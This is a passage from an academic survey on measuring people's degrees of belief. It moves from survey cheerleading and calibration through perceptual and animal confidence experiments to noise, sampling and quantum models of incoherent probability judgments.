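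However, the reduction doesn't directly measure insincerity. Payment may lead people to think harder and reach a new conclusion. A voter who distrusts government statistics might also give the official figure because she expects the researchers to reward it, while still believing it is false. In 2018 Adam Berinsky tried several ways of discouraging insincere answers about political rumours, and found little sign that people who endorsed the rumours were only pretending to believe them.

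Some answers are hard to explain as sincere. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009 and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which showed more people. About 15% of Trump voters chose the picture of Trump's crowd, which was visibly smaller, compared with about 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. So some people do engage in cheerleading, giving answers that support their side rather than answers they believe. How common this is probably depends on the question, and a rumour is easier to believe when nobody can check it by looking.

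Matthew Graham's "Measuring Misperceptions?" (2023) points to a different problem. Graham asked people the same factual questions more than once and found that even those who claimed to be 100% certain of a falsehood about climate change or vaccines often changed their answers. They were about as inconsistent as people who claimed to be certain of politically harmless falsehoods, such as that electrons are larger than atoms. Graham concludes that most such answers are guesses based on mistaken reasoning. Many of these respondents probably had no settled belief to misreport. If they had been cheerleading for their party, their answers should have been steadier, because party loyalty rarely changes within a few months.

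### Finding a credence or making one up

Graham's results raise the possibility that people often construct their credences when a researcher asks for them. Percent-chance answers about the economy are moderately stable. In the Michigan Survey of Consumers, people stated the chance that an investment in a stock fund would gain value within a year, and many answered again six months later. If one person's first answer was 10 points higher than another's, that person's second answer was about 4 points higher on average. Manski takes this as evidence that the differences between people's answers are more than noise. But someone who has never thought about stock funds could reason from the same general optimism both times and give similar answers without holding a credence in between.

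Most people are willing to give numbers, but their willingness doesn't show how far those numbers can be trusted. Manski cites experiments in which most participants preferred to express their own uncertainty in words but to receive other people's estimates as numbers. Nearly all would give numbers when the situation called for it. In his later review of the field, he discusses work by researchers who question whether people have well-defined probabilities at all.

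Philosophers disagree about what introspection could reveal. If Nora's credence in rain were just her disposition to bet, Jackson points out, a friend who watched her bet could know it as well as she does. Sinan Dogramaci argues that we have special access to our own credences, as we seem to have to our desires and fears. Jackson's proposed comparison with a character in a story could test this. If people assigned probabilities more readily to their own attitudes than to the character's, that would be some evidence of special access, though people also know more about themselves than about the character.

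Nora could also have a degree of confidence before she puts a number on it. She may notice that she is surer of rain than of a late train, and only then work out that "80" is about right. Her report would depend on a real state of mind and on how she converts it to a number on the spot. This would explain why answers can predict events yet shift with the wording of the question, the shape of the scale or, as Zihlmann found, an uninformative default.

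### Calibration

People are well calibrated if events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. If Nora is well calibrated, it rains on 80% of the days when she says the chance of rain is 80%. Judging her calibration takes many forecasts, because a single dry day is compatible with any forecast short of 100%. Psychologists have studied calibration since the early twentieth century, at first mostly in experts such as weather forecasters.

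A well-calibrated report can still misstate the speaker's belief. Suppose that half of all days start cloudy, and that it rains on 80% of the cloudy days and 20% of the clear ones. Nora knows this, so her credence in rain is 80% on cloudy days and 20% on clear ones. If she says "50%" every morning to avoid explaining herself, she will be perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half of all days, but every report will differ from her credence by 30 percentage points.

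Honest reports can be badly calibrated too. Suppose it rains on only 70% of the days when Nora's credence in rain is 0.9. If she says "90%", she is truthful but overconfident. If her employer makes her subtract 20 points from every such forecast, and she obeys without being persuaded, her reports will be calibrated but won't match what she believes. A researcher who made the same correction to her answers would forecast the weather better but describe her beliefs less accurately, which would make it harder to explain why she cancelled a picnic. Charness and colleagues mention a similar distinction between eliciting the most accurate report and eliciting the person's true belief, and note that the second may matter more for explaining choices already made.

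## Can confidence be inferred from behaviour and brain activity?

To find out whether Nora's "80" misstates her credence, we would need another way to measure it. Perception experiments come closest to providing one. Typically, a person glimpses a faint striped pattern, judges whether it tilts left or right, and rates their confidence. The experimenter controls how visible each pattern is and can show the person thousands of them, enough to work out how confident the person should be.

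### A noisy signal

The usual model assumes that each pattern produces a signal in the brain, *x*. The signal averages +*s* for right-tilting patterns and −*s* for left-tilting ones. Noise with a standard deviation of σ makes individual signals vary, so a left-tilting pattern sometimes produces a positive signal. If both directions are equally likely, the observer makes the fewest errors by answering "right" whenever *x* is above 0.

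Her confidence should depend on how much likelier that signal is with one direction than with the other. Both sets of signals follow a bell curve, whose height at *x* is proportional to exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the distance from the curve's average. The log odds of "right", which are the logarithm of the ratio of the two heights, are therefore

[(*x* + *s*)² − (*x* − *s*)²] / 2σ² = 2*sx*/σ².

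Suppose *s* is 0.5, σ is 1 and the signal is 1. The log odds are 1, so the odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the probability that the pattern tilts right is 2.7/3.7, or 73%. The same signal justifies less confidence if the pattern is hard to see and more if it is easy:

| Pattern | *s* | Log odds when *x* = 1 | Probability of "right" | Signal needed for 73% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.25 | 0.5 | 62% | 2 |
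| Medium | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 1 |
| Easy | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.5 |

The experimenter can't observe *x*, but can estimate *s*/σ from how often the person is right. For these three patterns, that would be about 60%, 69% and 84% of the time. The model then predicts how often someone who knows the difficulty should give each confidence rating.

### Do people report the probability of being right?

According to the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, people's confidence in a decision reflects this probability. Adler and Ma (2018) tested the hypothesis in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, using patterns from two categories. In one task, the tilts in both categories were centred on horizontal, with a standard deviation of 3° in the narrow category and 12° in the wide one. Suppose someone perceives a tilt of 8°. If they saw the pattern perfectly, there is a 12% chance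 that it came from the narrow category. If the pattern was so faint that the error in their perception has a standard deviation of 10°, the chance is 56%, because a much smaller tilt could easily have looked like 8°.

Eleven people each judged 4,320 patterns in this task and a simpler one, at six levels of visibility. Adler and Ma did not reward them with a scoring rule, because that would have trained them to use one particular definition of confidence. The Bayesian model fitted far better than a model that ignored visibility, but two simpler rules fitted better still. In these rules, the boundaries between ratings shift with the noise or with its square, and the person never calculates a probability. Both rules beat the Bayesian model by more than 1,100 on Adler and Ma's measure of fit, where a difference of 5 counts as very strong evidence. They also fitted better when the Bayesian model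 allowed for mistaken beliefs about the categories. Aitchison, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, had found more support for the Bayesian hypothesis when people made their choice first and rated their confidence in it afterwards. Separating the two steps in this way made little difference in Adler and Ma's task.

With only two options, the probability of the better one and its lead over the other always rise together. Li and Ma (2020), in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, added a third option so that the two quantities could vary separately. Participants saw three clouds of coloured dots and judged which cloud a black dot belonged to. Suppose the probabilities are 50%, 45% and 5% in one case, and 50%, 25% and 25% in another. The Bayesian hypothesis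 predicts equal confidence, because the best option has the same probability in both cases. In three experiments with 11 to 13 people each, the best-fitting model was one in which confidence depended on the best option's lead over the second best, which is 5 percentage points in the first case and 25 in the second.

These participants may have had reasonable credences. The winning model still starts from the probability of each group, and differs from the Bayesian hypothesis only in its assumption about what people mean by "confident". Li and Ma suggest that people were reporting how sure they were that they had made the best possible choice.

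Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*, returned to two options and made the calculation as easy as they could. Someone who reports probabilities should need a stronger signal to say "73%" when the pattern is hard to see, as in the last column of the table. Someone who reports the strength of the signal would use the same cut-off for hard and easy patterns. Xue and colleagues divided the difference between the two cut-offs by their sum, so that 0 means no change. In three experiments with 20 people each, the cut-offs changed by 0.09, 0.17 and 0.19 when measured as signal strength, but by 0.44, 0.46 and 0.51 when measured as log odds. The Bayesian hypothesis predicts no change in the log odds. The result held even when participants knew the difficulty in advance, and when the difficulty stayed constant for 120 trials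 with feedback after each. In the second half of that last experiment, people came closer to the Bayesian pattern.

The result is consistent with people taking visibility into account, because Xue and colleagues measured signals in units of noise. A fixed cut-off on their scale would therefore shift with the noise on Adler and Ma's. A later experiment, reported in *Probability versus Evidence* (Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2026), is harder to reconcile with any calculation of probability. Participants judged which of three to five clouds contained the most dots. Adding dots to every cloud in the same proportion made participants more confident but no more accurate, and none of the probability-based models predicted this.

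A Bayesian can reply that people calculate correctly, but from mistaken or incomplete beliefs about the task. Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021), in *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, used a model of this kind to predict monkeys' wagers and reproduce some familiar gaps between confidence and accuracy. Xue and colleagues warn that such a model can fit any data if researchers have enough freedom in choosing the mistaken beliefs.

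People might also have accurate credences but use a cruder rule to turn them into ratings. Xue and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They found the same pattern in their three earlier experiments when they ignored the ratings and treated faster decisions as more confident. Like survey answers, then, these ratings are informative, but we can't take them at face value as probabilities.

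### Opting out and waiting

Animals can't rate their confidence, so researchers offer them choices that should depend on it. In an experiment by Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen, described in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, monkeys looked at one of two targets to report which way a cloud of dots was moving. On some trials they could look at a third target instead, for a smaller but certain reward. A monkey that values the certain reward at 60% of the full one, and tries to maximize its average reward, should opt out whenever its confidence is below 60%. But a monkey might also opt out because its attention has wandered, and whenever it opts out, the experimenter doesn't learn which direction it would have chosen.

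In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) measured a choice and a wager in the same trial. The wager was how long the rat waited for water. Ten rats smelled a mixture of two odours and went to the left or right port depending on which odour was stronger. Correct choices earned water after a random delay. Wrong choices earned nothing, but the rat got no signal that it was wrong, so water became less likely the longer it waited. After a small share of correct choices, the experimenters withheld the water to see how long the rat would stay.

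Let *C* be the rat's confidence when it arrives, τ the average delay, and *k* the rewards per second it could expect if it left and started a new trial. The best time to wait is

τ × ln[ *C*/(1 − *C*) × (1 − *k*τ)/(*k*τ) ].

If τ is 1.5 seconds and *k* is 0.2, a rat with a confidence of 0.9 should wait 4.6 seconds, and a rat with a confidence of 0.6 should wait 1.9 seconds. Each leaves when its confidence has fallen to 0.3, because the water is then no more likely to arrive in the next moment than a reward elsewhere. If *k* were 0.4, the first rat should leave after only 2.7 seconds, even though it was just as confident when it arrived. We can therefore infer a rat's credence from its waiting time only if we know what else affects how long it waits, as with Nora's price for a bet.

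The rats behaved much as the model predicts. For a given mixture of intermediate difficulty, they were right more often when they waited longer. With easier mixtures, they waited longer after correct choices but gave up sooner after errors. This makes sense because rats get an easy mixture wrong only when noise pushes the signal to the wrong side. The signal usually ends up only slightly on that side, so the rat has only weak evidence for its choice. Reaction times are a poorer guide to confidence. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* describes another rat study in which waiting times reflected confidence much more faithfully.

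### Neurons that track confidence

In *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence* (2008), Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues recorded from neurons in rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, during an odour task. Many of the neurons fired at rates that closely matched the predictions of confidence models. Learned links between particular odours and rewards could not readily explain the match. In later recordings, some neurons in this region tracked confidence in the same way whether rats were judging odours or sounds.

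Lak and colleagues temporarily silenced the region with a drug in four rats. The rats judged the odours as accurately as before and waited as long on average, but their waiting times predicted less accurately whether they were right. The region therefore seems necessary for using confidence to decide how long to wait. It might calculate the confidence itself or receive it from elsewhere.

The recordings don't show whether the neurons track the strength of the signal or the probability of being right, because a stronger signal always means a higher probability when only the odour mixture varies. To separate the two, Adler and Ma recommend also varying the reliability of the evidence, and Li and Ma recommend using more than two options. Even then, researchers would identify a "confidence neuron" by comparing its firing with a model tested on behaviour, so the recordings can't yet correct the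 behavioural measures. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same signal model to artificial networks, where similar questions arise.

### Does the animal represent its uncertainty?

Sceptics have argued that an animal can pass these tests without representing uncertainty. It might have learned that certain stimuli rarely lead to food, and avoid them. It might also opt out because neither of the main responses attracts it strongly. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews experiments designed to rule out these explanations. To prevent animals from learning the value of each stimulus, some researchers delayed all rewards and penalties until the end of a series of trials, or tested whether animals could transfer opting out to new tasks. Others had animals bet before or after the test, so that betting didn't compete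 with answering. Apes and macaques still succeeded, and Subias and colleagues report a consensus that simple associative learning can't fully explain the results.

Carruthers and Williams (2019) make a different objection in *Comparative Metacognition*. They think the animals estimate the risk of an action, such as the risk that choosing the left port will bring no water, which an animal can do without having any thoughts about its own mind. In reply, researchers point to cases where an animal's judgement of its performance does not match its actual performance. For example, damage to one part of the prefrontal cortex can leave monkeys' memory or perception intact but impair their bets on whether they are right, and misleading cues can make healthy monkeys overestimate how well they will do.

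This dispute matters more for the study of self-awareness than for the measurement of belief. A rat's estimate of the chance that water will come is a degree of confidence about the world, whether or not the rat knows it has one. So even if Carruthers and Williams are right, waiting times still measure something like a credence. The simple learning explanation is a more serious problem for measuring belief, because a rat that had only formed a habit of waiting a certain time after a certain smell might not be estimating the chance of water at all.

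### From tilted patterns to politics

Nobody can calculate how confident a voter should be that a tax cut will raise wages, or how confident a historian should be that a letter is a forgery. Experimenters don't control the strength of the evidence in these cases, and they can't ask the same question 4,000 times, because people remember their earlier answers. Opinions like these also depend on arguments and on whom people trust, and the signal model includes neither.

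In *Confidence in naturalistic decision making*, Shekhar, Cleeremans and Rahnev (2026) used a more realistic task. They showed 57 people 195 film clips and asked questions about them, such as the colour of an object or what a character felt. Participants were right 81% of the time, with an average confidence of 75%. Their confidence predicted their accuracy better than it usually does in simple perceptual tasks. However, the number of people in a scene affected confidence without affecting accuracy, and participants were most confident about moderately exciting clips, where they were least accurate. Because the questions were about something participants had just seen, we can't use the results to calculate people's confidence in their political beliefs, but we have reason to expect that irrelevant features of a political subject can affect it.

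The warning about what "confident" means is easier to apply elsewhere. If we ask a voter how confident she is in her prediction of who will win a three-way election, she might report the favourite's lead, so we should ask for each candidate's chance of winning. We can use the method there too, by stating how a belief should affect several kinds of behaviour and checking whether one credence fits them all.

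### When words and actions disagree

Suppose a man says he is 95% sure that officials rig the elections in his county, but he queues for two hours to vote. His behaviour is compatible with what he says, because he may think a 5% chance of an honest count is worth the wait, or he may vote out of duty. But if he makes the claim only to support his party, it is poorer evidence of what he believes than his behaviour is.

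Offering him a bet might help. Suppose he would rather have a ticket with a 30% chance of winning £10 than one that pays £10 if an independent recount finds fraud. That suggests his credence that the recount will find fraud is below 0.3. But he may expect the officials to rig the recount too, so we would have to ask about that, and then perhaps offer a bet on evidence he trusts.

Neither people's actions nor their own explanations of those actions always reveal what they believe. In *Monitoring without metacognition* (2004), Carruthers suggests that when people in uncertainty experiments say they opted out because they felt unsure, they may be interpreting their behaviour after the fact rather than reporting its cause.

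Sometimes no single credence fits everything a person says and does, even after we allow for motives and noise. The rats with a silenced orbitofrontal cortex used the odours well when choosing a port but poorly when deciding how long to wait, so the same information influenced one action more than the other. A person's belief might similarly guide what he says in an argument but not what he does with his money. If the man's bets keep implying a credence of 0.3 while he keeps saying 95%, we should report both figures and the circumstances in which each applies, because their average, 0.625, describes neither his words nor his bets.

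## Do measured degrees of belief obey the laws of probability?

Suppose Nora says the chance of rain is 74%, the chance of rain and a late train is 58%, and the chance of rain and a punctual train is 26%. Her answers are incoherent, because the last two should add up to the first but come to 84%. Her credences may be incoherent too, or they may be coherent and our questions may distort her reports of them. Psychologists in the 1970s and 1980s mostly concluded from answers like these that people's credences are incoherent. More recently, several groups have built response models in which a person with coherent credences would give incoherent answers.

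### Linda and the weather

In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was 31, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked people to rank statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement." The second can't be more probable than the first, because it is true only if the first is. Ranking it higher is called the conjunction fallacy. At first, separate groups each saw only one of the two statements, and the longer one got the higher average ranking. When the same people saw both, more than 80% still ranked the longer one higher.

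Some participants may have misunderstood the question, for example by taking "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she isn't a feminist. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) reviews experiments designed to prevent this. When participants place bets instead of judging probabilities, or can choose "bank teller and not a feminist" as a third option, between 10% and 50% commit the conjunction fallacy. Asking how many women like Linda fit each description typically lowers the rate to between 20% and 40%. The original question therefore made the fallacy more common, but some participants still commit it when the question is changed.

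Tversky and Kahneman thought that people were judging how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group. But people also commit the fallacy about imaginary aliens, for whom they have no stereotypes, and about the weather. Costello and Watts analysed answers from 83 students in Dublin about 12 pairs of weather conditions, such as "cloudy" and "sleety". In 49% of cases, a student rated a combination such as "cloudy and sleety" more probable than one of its parts. In 51%, a student rated an alternative such as "cloudy or sleety" less probable than one of its parts, which also breaks the laws of probability. Asking for the number of days out of 100 with such weather, instead of a probability, made little difference.

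### When the parts exceed the whole

In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler reported a study in which Stanford students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death had various causes. The average estimate for natural causes was 58%. The average estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

Their explanation, support theory, is that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, *s*, and the judged probability of A rather than B is *s*(A) / [*s*(A) + *s*(B)]. A more detailed description reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook, so it has at least as much support as a vague description of the same event. Suppose that for Nora, "the train will be late" has a support of 2 and "the train will be on time" has a support of 3. She will put the chance of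 a delay at 2/5, or 40%. If we ask about a delay "because of a signal failure, a missing driver or anything else", the support might rise to 3 and her answer to 50%. In both cases, her probabilities for late and on time add up to 100%, which agrees with evidence that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to about 100% on average.

If support theory is right, Nora has no single credence that the train will be late, because her confidence depends on how we describe that event. However, the theory implies that a more detailed description can never make an event seem less likely. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, cite experiments in which mentioning unusual details did make an event seem less likely. They suggest that unusual examples lead people to search for cases that are hard to bring to mind.

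### Coherent credences and noisy answers

Costello and Watts propose that people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases, and misread each case with some small probability *d*. If Nora remembers 100 mornings like this one, 80 of them rainy, and *d* is 0.1, she will on average count 72 of the rainy mornings correctly and mistake 2 of the dry ones for rainy. Her answer will average 74%. In general, if *P* is the probability she would give without errors, her average answer is

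(1 − 2*d*)*P* + *d*.

The errors therefore pull answers towards 50%. Nobody paid the Dublin students for accuracy, so this pull is separate from any bias towards the centre that payments cause. Here is what it does to the credences that Nora had at the beginning:

| Proposition | Credence | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.80 | 74% |
| Late train | 0.65 | 62% |
| Rain and late train | 0.60 | 58% |
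| Rain or late train | 0.85 | 78% |
| Rain and punctual train | 0.20 | 26% |

Nora's incoherent answers could thus come from coherent credences. The model also predicts which combinations of answers will break the laws of probability. Those laws imply that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is always 0. Her answers satisfy this equation, since 74 + 62 and 58 + 78 both equal 136. Each answer contains an extra *d*, and the *d*s cancel because we add two answers and subtract two. This leaves 1 − 2*d* times the same sum for her credences, which is 0 because they are coherent. If we add her answers for the two kinds of rainy morning and subtract her answer for rain, one *d* is left over, which is the 10-point excess we started with. For the same reason, answers about *n* mutually exclusive parts should add up to (*n* − 1)*d* more than the answer about the whole. A *d* of 0.075 would produce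 the 15-point excess in the study of causes of death.

Costello and Watts tested these predictions with the first group's answers and new answers from 66 students about nine pairs of weather conditions. Both groups answered on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Combination of answers | Predicted average | Observed average |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), first group | 0 | 0.7 |
| The same, second group | 0 | −3.9 |
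| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B), second group | 0 | 3.8 |
| Four combinations with one *d* left over | The same for all four | 22.5 to 26.5 |
| Two combinations with two left over | Twice as much | 48.7 and 52.7 |

These results are impressive, especially the doubling in the last row, but the zeros are less exact than Costello and Watts suggest. The paper averages −3.9 and 3.8 to get −0.01, which is close to the predicted zero only because the two errors cancel. Each figure would be more than three standard errors from zero if all the answers were independent, but each student contributed nine values, so the evidence is weaker than that.

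They also argue, too strongly, that mental shortcuts could make the errors cancel only if the shortcuts followed the laws of probability. Suppose people judge "A and B" by averaging the probabilities of A and B, with a weight of 0.8 on the lower one, and judge "A or B" the same way but with a weight of 0.8 on the higher one. If A has a probability of 0.80 and B has 0.65, their judgments are 0.68 and 0.77, which add up to 1.45, as do 0.80 and 0.65. The errors cancel, but the 0.68 breaks the laws of probability, because "A and B" can't be more probable than B.

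The results for individual pairs in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, by Costello, Watts and Fisher, are better evidence against averaging. The first group's average answers were 74% for a cold day, 72% for a windy day and 64% for a day that was both. An average of 74% and 72% can't be as low as 64%.

The noise model attributes the conjunction fallacy to random errors, which will sometimes put someone's answers in the wrong order if their credences in "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" are close together. But this should happen at most half the time, and the students' average answers were sometimes in the wrong order too, such as 24% for sleet but 37% for cloud and sleet. A later version of the model therefore assumes that people make more errors when they judge combinations. Suppose someone's credence is 0.05 that Linda is a bank teller and 0.04 that she is a feminist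 bank teller. With error rates of 0.1 for the simple statement and 0.15 for the combination, the average answers would be 14% and 17.8%.

Some of the evidence for this account is weaker than it looks. Costello and Watts estimated each student's *d* from the leftover amounts and found that students with a higher *d* committed the fallacy more often (a correlation of 0.57). But someone who gives high answers for combinations will automatically score higher on both measures. Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy probability judgment, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality*, object that the model doesn't fit recent experiments by Tentori and others, which found that people commit the fallacy more often when the first part of a combination makes the added part more likely. Costello and colleagues reply that some reasonable error rates would reproduce this pattern.

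The estimated error rate is also very high. A leftover of about 25 points means that people misread one case in four when they judge combinations, so their average estimate for a combination could not be below 25%. But the first group's average for a sunny and sleety day was 18%. That group was made up of different students, who may have made fewer errors, but people often give much lower figures for rare events.

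### Correcting for a small sample

In the Bayesian sampler, the model proposed by Zhu and colleagues, people remember or imagine a few cases without misreading any, and then allow for having so few. Someone who imagines throwing a ball at a coconut once, and hits it, would be rash to conclude that she can't miss. She does better to treat the throw as evidence and combine it with a prior, an initial assumption about how probabilities are distributed. With the prior that Zhu and colleagues use, this amounts to adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures. If *k* of her *N* cases are successes, she answers

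(*k* + β) / (*N* + 2β).

When β is 1, one success in one throw gives an answer of 2/3. If Nora thinks of eight mornings and her credence in rain is 0.80, an average of 6.4 will be rainy, and her answer will average 7.4/10, or 74%. This is the same figure as before, because the two models predict the same average for simple events whenever *d* = β/(*N* + 2β). In this model, the pull towards 50% is a sensible correction that makes individual answers more accurate but less coherent with one another.

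The two models make different predictions about conditional probabilities. Suppose it is icy on 10% of days, frosty on 10%, and both on 8%, so the probability of ice on a frosty day is 80%. In the Bayesian sampler, people imagine only frosty days, and their answers are pulled toward 50% as usual, averaging 74%. In the noise model, people look through all their remembered days, and if *d* is 0.1 they will count 18 in every 100 as frosty. Half of those are mistakes, and ice is rare on days that weren't really frosty, so their answers should average only 43%.

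Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people about "icy" and "frosty" weather, and about "normal" and "typical" weather. The two kinds of weather in each pair tend to occur together, but the second pair is more common. For each pair, the researchers calculated four combinations of answers, each of which should average zero under the noise model. One combination tests whether the probability of icy weather equals the weighted average of its probabilities on frosty days and on other days, based on how common those days are. Seven of the eight averages differed from zero, in the directions the Bayesian sampler predicted. The sampler also best accounted for the average answers of 40 people, compared with 18 for the noise model.

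In a second experiment, with 84 people and less closely related weather conditions, these combinations couldn't distinguish between the models, but the sampler still fitted each person's average answers better for 52 of them. When Zhu and colleagues also considered the spread of individual answers, the sampler did better only if they assumed that people think of about 17 cases or fewer. If they allowed larger samples, the noise model did as well as the sampler in the first experiment and better in the second.

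Asking the same question repeatedly could provide a clearer test. In the Bayesian sampler with β at 1, someone who is certain of rain and thinks of eight mornings will always answer 90%, because all eight are rainy. In the noise model, her answers will average 90% but vary, because she misreads a different number of mornings each time. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* uses this kind of variation to estimate how many cases people think of under each model.

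### Questions that change the answers

The quantum model of Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues uses the mathematics of quantum physics without assuming that the brain relies on quantum processes to think. It represents a belief state as an arrow and each question as a pair of lines at right angles, one for "yes" and one for "no". The probability of a "yes" is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and the "yes" line. Answering the question moves the arrow onto the line for that answer, which changes the probabilities for the next question.

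Suppose that a person's arrow is 60° from the "yes" line for "Linda is a bank teller" and 30° from the "yes" line for "Linda is a feminist", and that these two lines are 30° apart. If asked only whether Linda is a bank teller, the person says "yes" with probability cos² 60°, or 0.25. If the person first considers whether Linda is a feminist, the probability of a "yes" is cos² 30°, or 0.75, and that answer moves the arrow onto the "feminist" line, 30° from the "bank teller" line. The probability of then saying "yes" to "bank teller" is also 0.75. The conjunction therefore gets a probability of 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, more than twice that of "bank teller" alone. The model assumes that people consider the more likely part first if neither part causes the other.

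So the order of two questions affects the answers, but it should not affect the proportion of people who give the same answer to both. In the example, the lines for matching answers are always 30° apart, so the second answer matches the first with probability 0.75 in either order. In any number of dimensions, the probability of matching answers is the same in both orders. If A and B are the operations that project the arrow onto each "yes", this probability is the expected value of ABA + (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A). Because applying a projection twice has the same effect as applying it once, the expression multiplies out to 1 − A − B + AB + BA, which stays the same if we swap A and B.

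A 1997 Gallup poll asked Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Al Gore was. For Clinton, 50% said "yes" when his name came first and 57% when it came second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. Among people who answered both questions, about 78% gave the same answer for both men, whichever name came first. In 2014 Zheng Wang, Tyler Solloway, Richard Shiffrin and Busemeyer reported that the share of matching answers was nearly equal in the two orders across 70 national surveys. This is a striking success for the model, which has no parameters that could have been adjusted to produce the equality.

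However, the equality would also hold if changing the order of the questions only moved people between "yes to both" and "no to both". In 2018 David Kellen, Henrik Singmann and William Batchelder described models based on ordinary probability that account for the equality.

The quantum model fits people's judgments about the weather less well. It allows frequent conjunction fallacies only when people can't consider two events together, perhaps because they have rarely encountered the combination. Irish students have experienced many cold, cloudy days, but Costello and colleagues found fallacy rates of 37% to 66% across the 12 pairs. The model also implies that the answers for "A and B", "A and not B" and "B and not A" should add up to the answer for "A or B", as long as people consider A and B in the same order each time. For the second group's nine pairs, the sum exceeded the answer for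 "A or B" by an average of 38 to 67 points, depending on the pair. When one event causes another, the model predicts that people will rate the conjunction above the effect but not above the cause. In the experiments, they rated it above each equally often. So the surveys give some support to the model as an account of successive answers, but it doesn't explain how people judge combinations.

### Learning from evidence

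In the 1960s, psychologists used poker chips drawn from bags to test whether people conditionalize. *The Bayesian boom* (Hahn, 2014) points out that such tests leave researchers no room to adjust the theory, because the experiment fixes every probability. Suppose one bag contains 70% red chips and the other 30%, and we choose a bag by tossing a coin. If we draw 12 chips, putting each one back, and get 8 red and 4 blue, the odds are (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, that we chose the mostly red bag. That is a probability of 97%, but Ward Edwards reported in 1968 that people typically said between 70% and 80%.

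This pattern is called conservatism, and people who show it seem to learn too little from the evidence. But the pattern could also be an effect of how they answer. With *d* at 0.25, a person whose credence was exactly right would say 73% on average.

Noise can't explain base-rate neglect so easily. In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky told one group of people that a description came from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another group that it came from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. One description, of a man called Dick, gave no clue to his profession, so the two groups should have put the probability that he was an engineer at 30% and 70%. Even with *d* at 0.25, their answers should have averaged 40% and 60%. The median in both groups was 50%. Costello and Watts list base-rate neglect among the biases their model doesn't address.

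People may also favour a hypothesis because it explains the evidence well. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie found that mock jurors were more inclined to convict when the order of the evidence made it easy to construct a story of the crime. Douven and Schupbach (2015), in *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, looked for such an effect using two urns. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. The experimenter chose an urn by tossing a coin and drew ten balls from it, without putting any back. After each draw, 26 participants rated how well each urn explained the draws so far, and estimated the probability that the chosen urn was A. The correct probabilities accounted for 83% of the variation in their estimates of this probability, and adding the ratings of the explanations raised this to 90%.

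The ratings may not have influenced the answers, though. Someone who already thought that the balls came from urn A might have rated it the better explanation for that reason. Douven and Schupbach therefore replaced the ratings with measures of explanatory quality calculated from the probabilities, and the best of these still raised the figure from 83% to 86%. But when both urns are equally likely at the start, that measure depends only on the correct probability of urn A, so it could have improved the predictions just by fitting a curve instead of a straight line. Even so, the result counts against the noise model, which predicts a straight line, and Douven (2019) notes in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning* that the model can't account for these data.

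Evidence can also take the form of a conditional probability. Strößner and Hahn (2023), in *How Well Do Humans Learn Conditional Probabilities?*, told people stories about someone like Pierre, who thinks his friend Maria probably won't be back for dinner, whether she went out by boat or by bike. Pierre then learns that she will probably be back if she went by bike. Participants rated how he should change his opinion about whether she would be back, on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to 2 (much more likely). The average rating was 0.54, which is in the correct direction. When the story was reversed, so that he should have become less confident, the average was −0.39. These averages leave out 60 of the 117 participants, mostly because they failed too many comprehension checks. With everyone included, the second average was −0.02, so the apparent failure to learn may be partly due to participants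 misunderstanding the story.

### Is there a coherent credence behind the answers?

*Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments* points out that the noise model and the Bayesian sampler both assume that people's underlying credences are coherent. Zhu and colleagues could not observe these credences, so they estimated three for each pair of weather conditions and calculated the rest by the laws of probability. They compared the results with 20 different answers per pair, so the models could have fitted badly. But every model they compared assumes coherence, so the fact that one fits better than another doesn't support that assumption.

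The assumption is most plausible if people count cases from a single store of memories, since the number of rainy mornings in any list must equal the number with a late train plus the number without. But different questions can bring different cases to mind. In another of their 1983 experiments, Tversky and Kahneman asked some people how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "-ing", and asked others how many would have "n" as the sixth letter. The average estimates were 13.4 and 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Random misreading is a poor explanation, because misreading even one word in a hundred would add about 20 to both estimates, which is more than either average. If people's credences depend on which cases come to mind, these credences were already incoherent before people expressed them as numbers.

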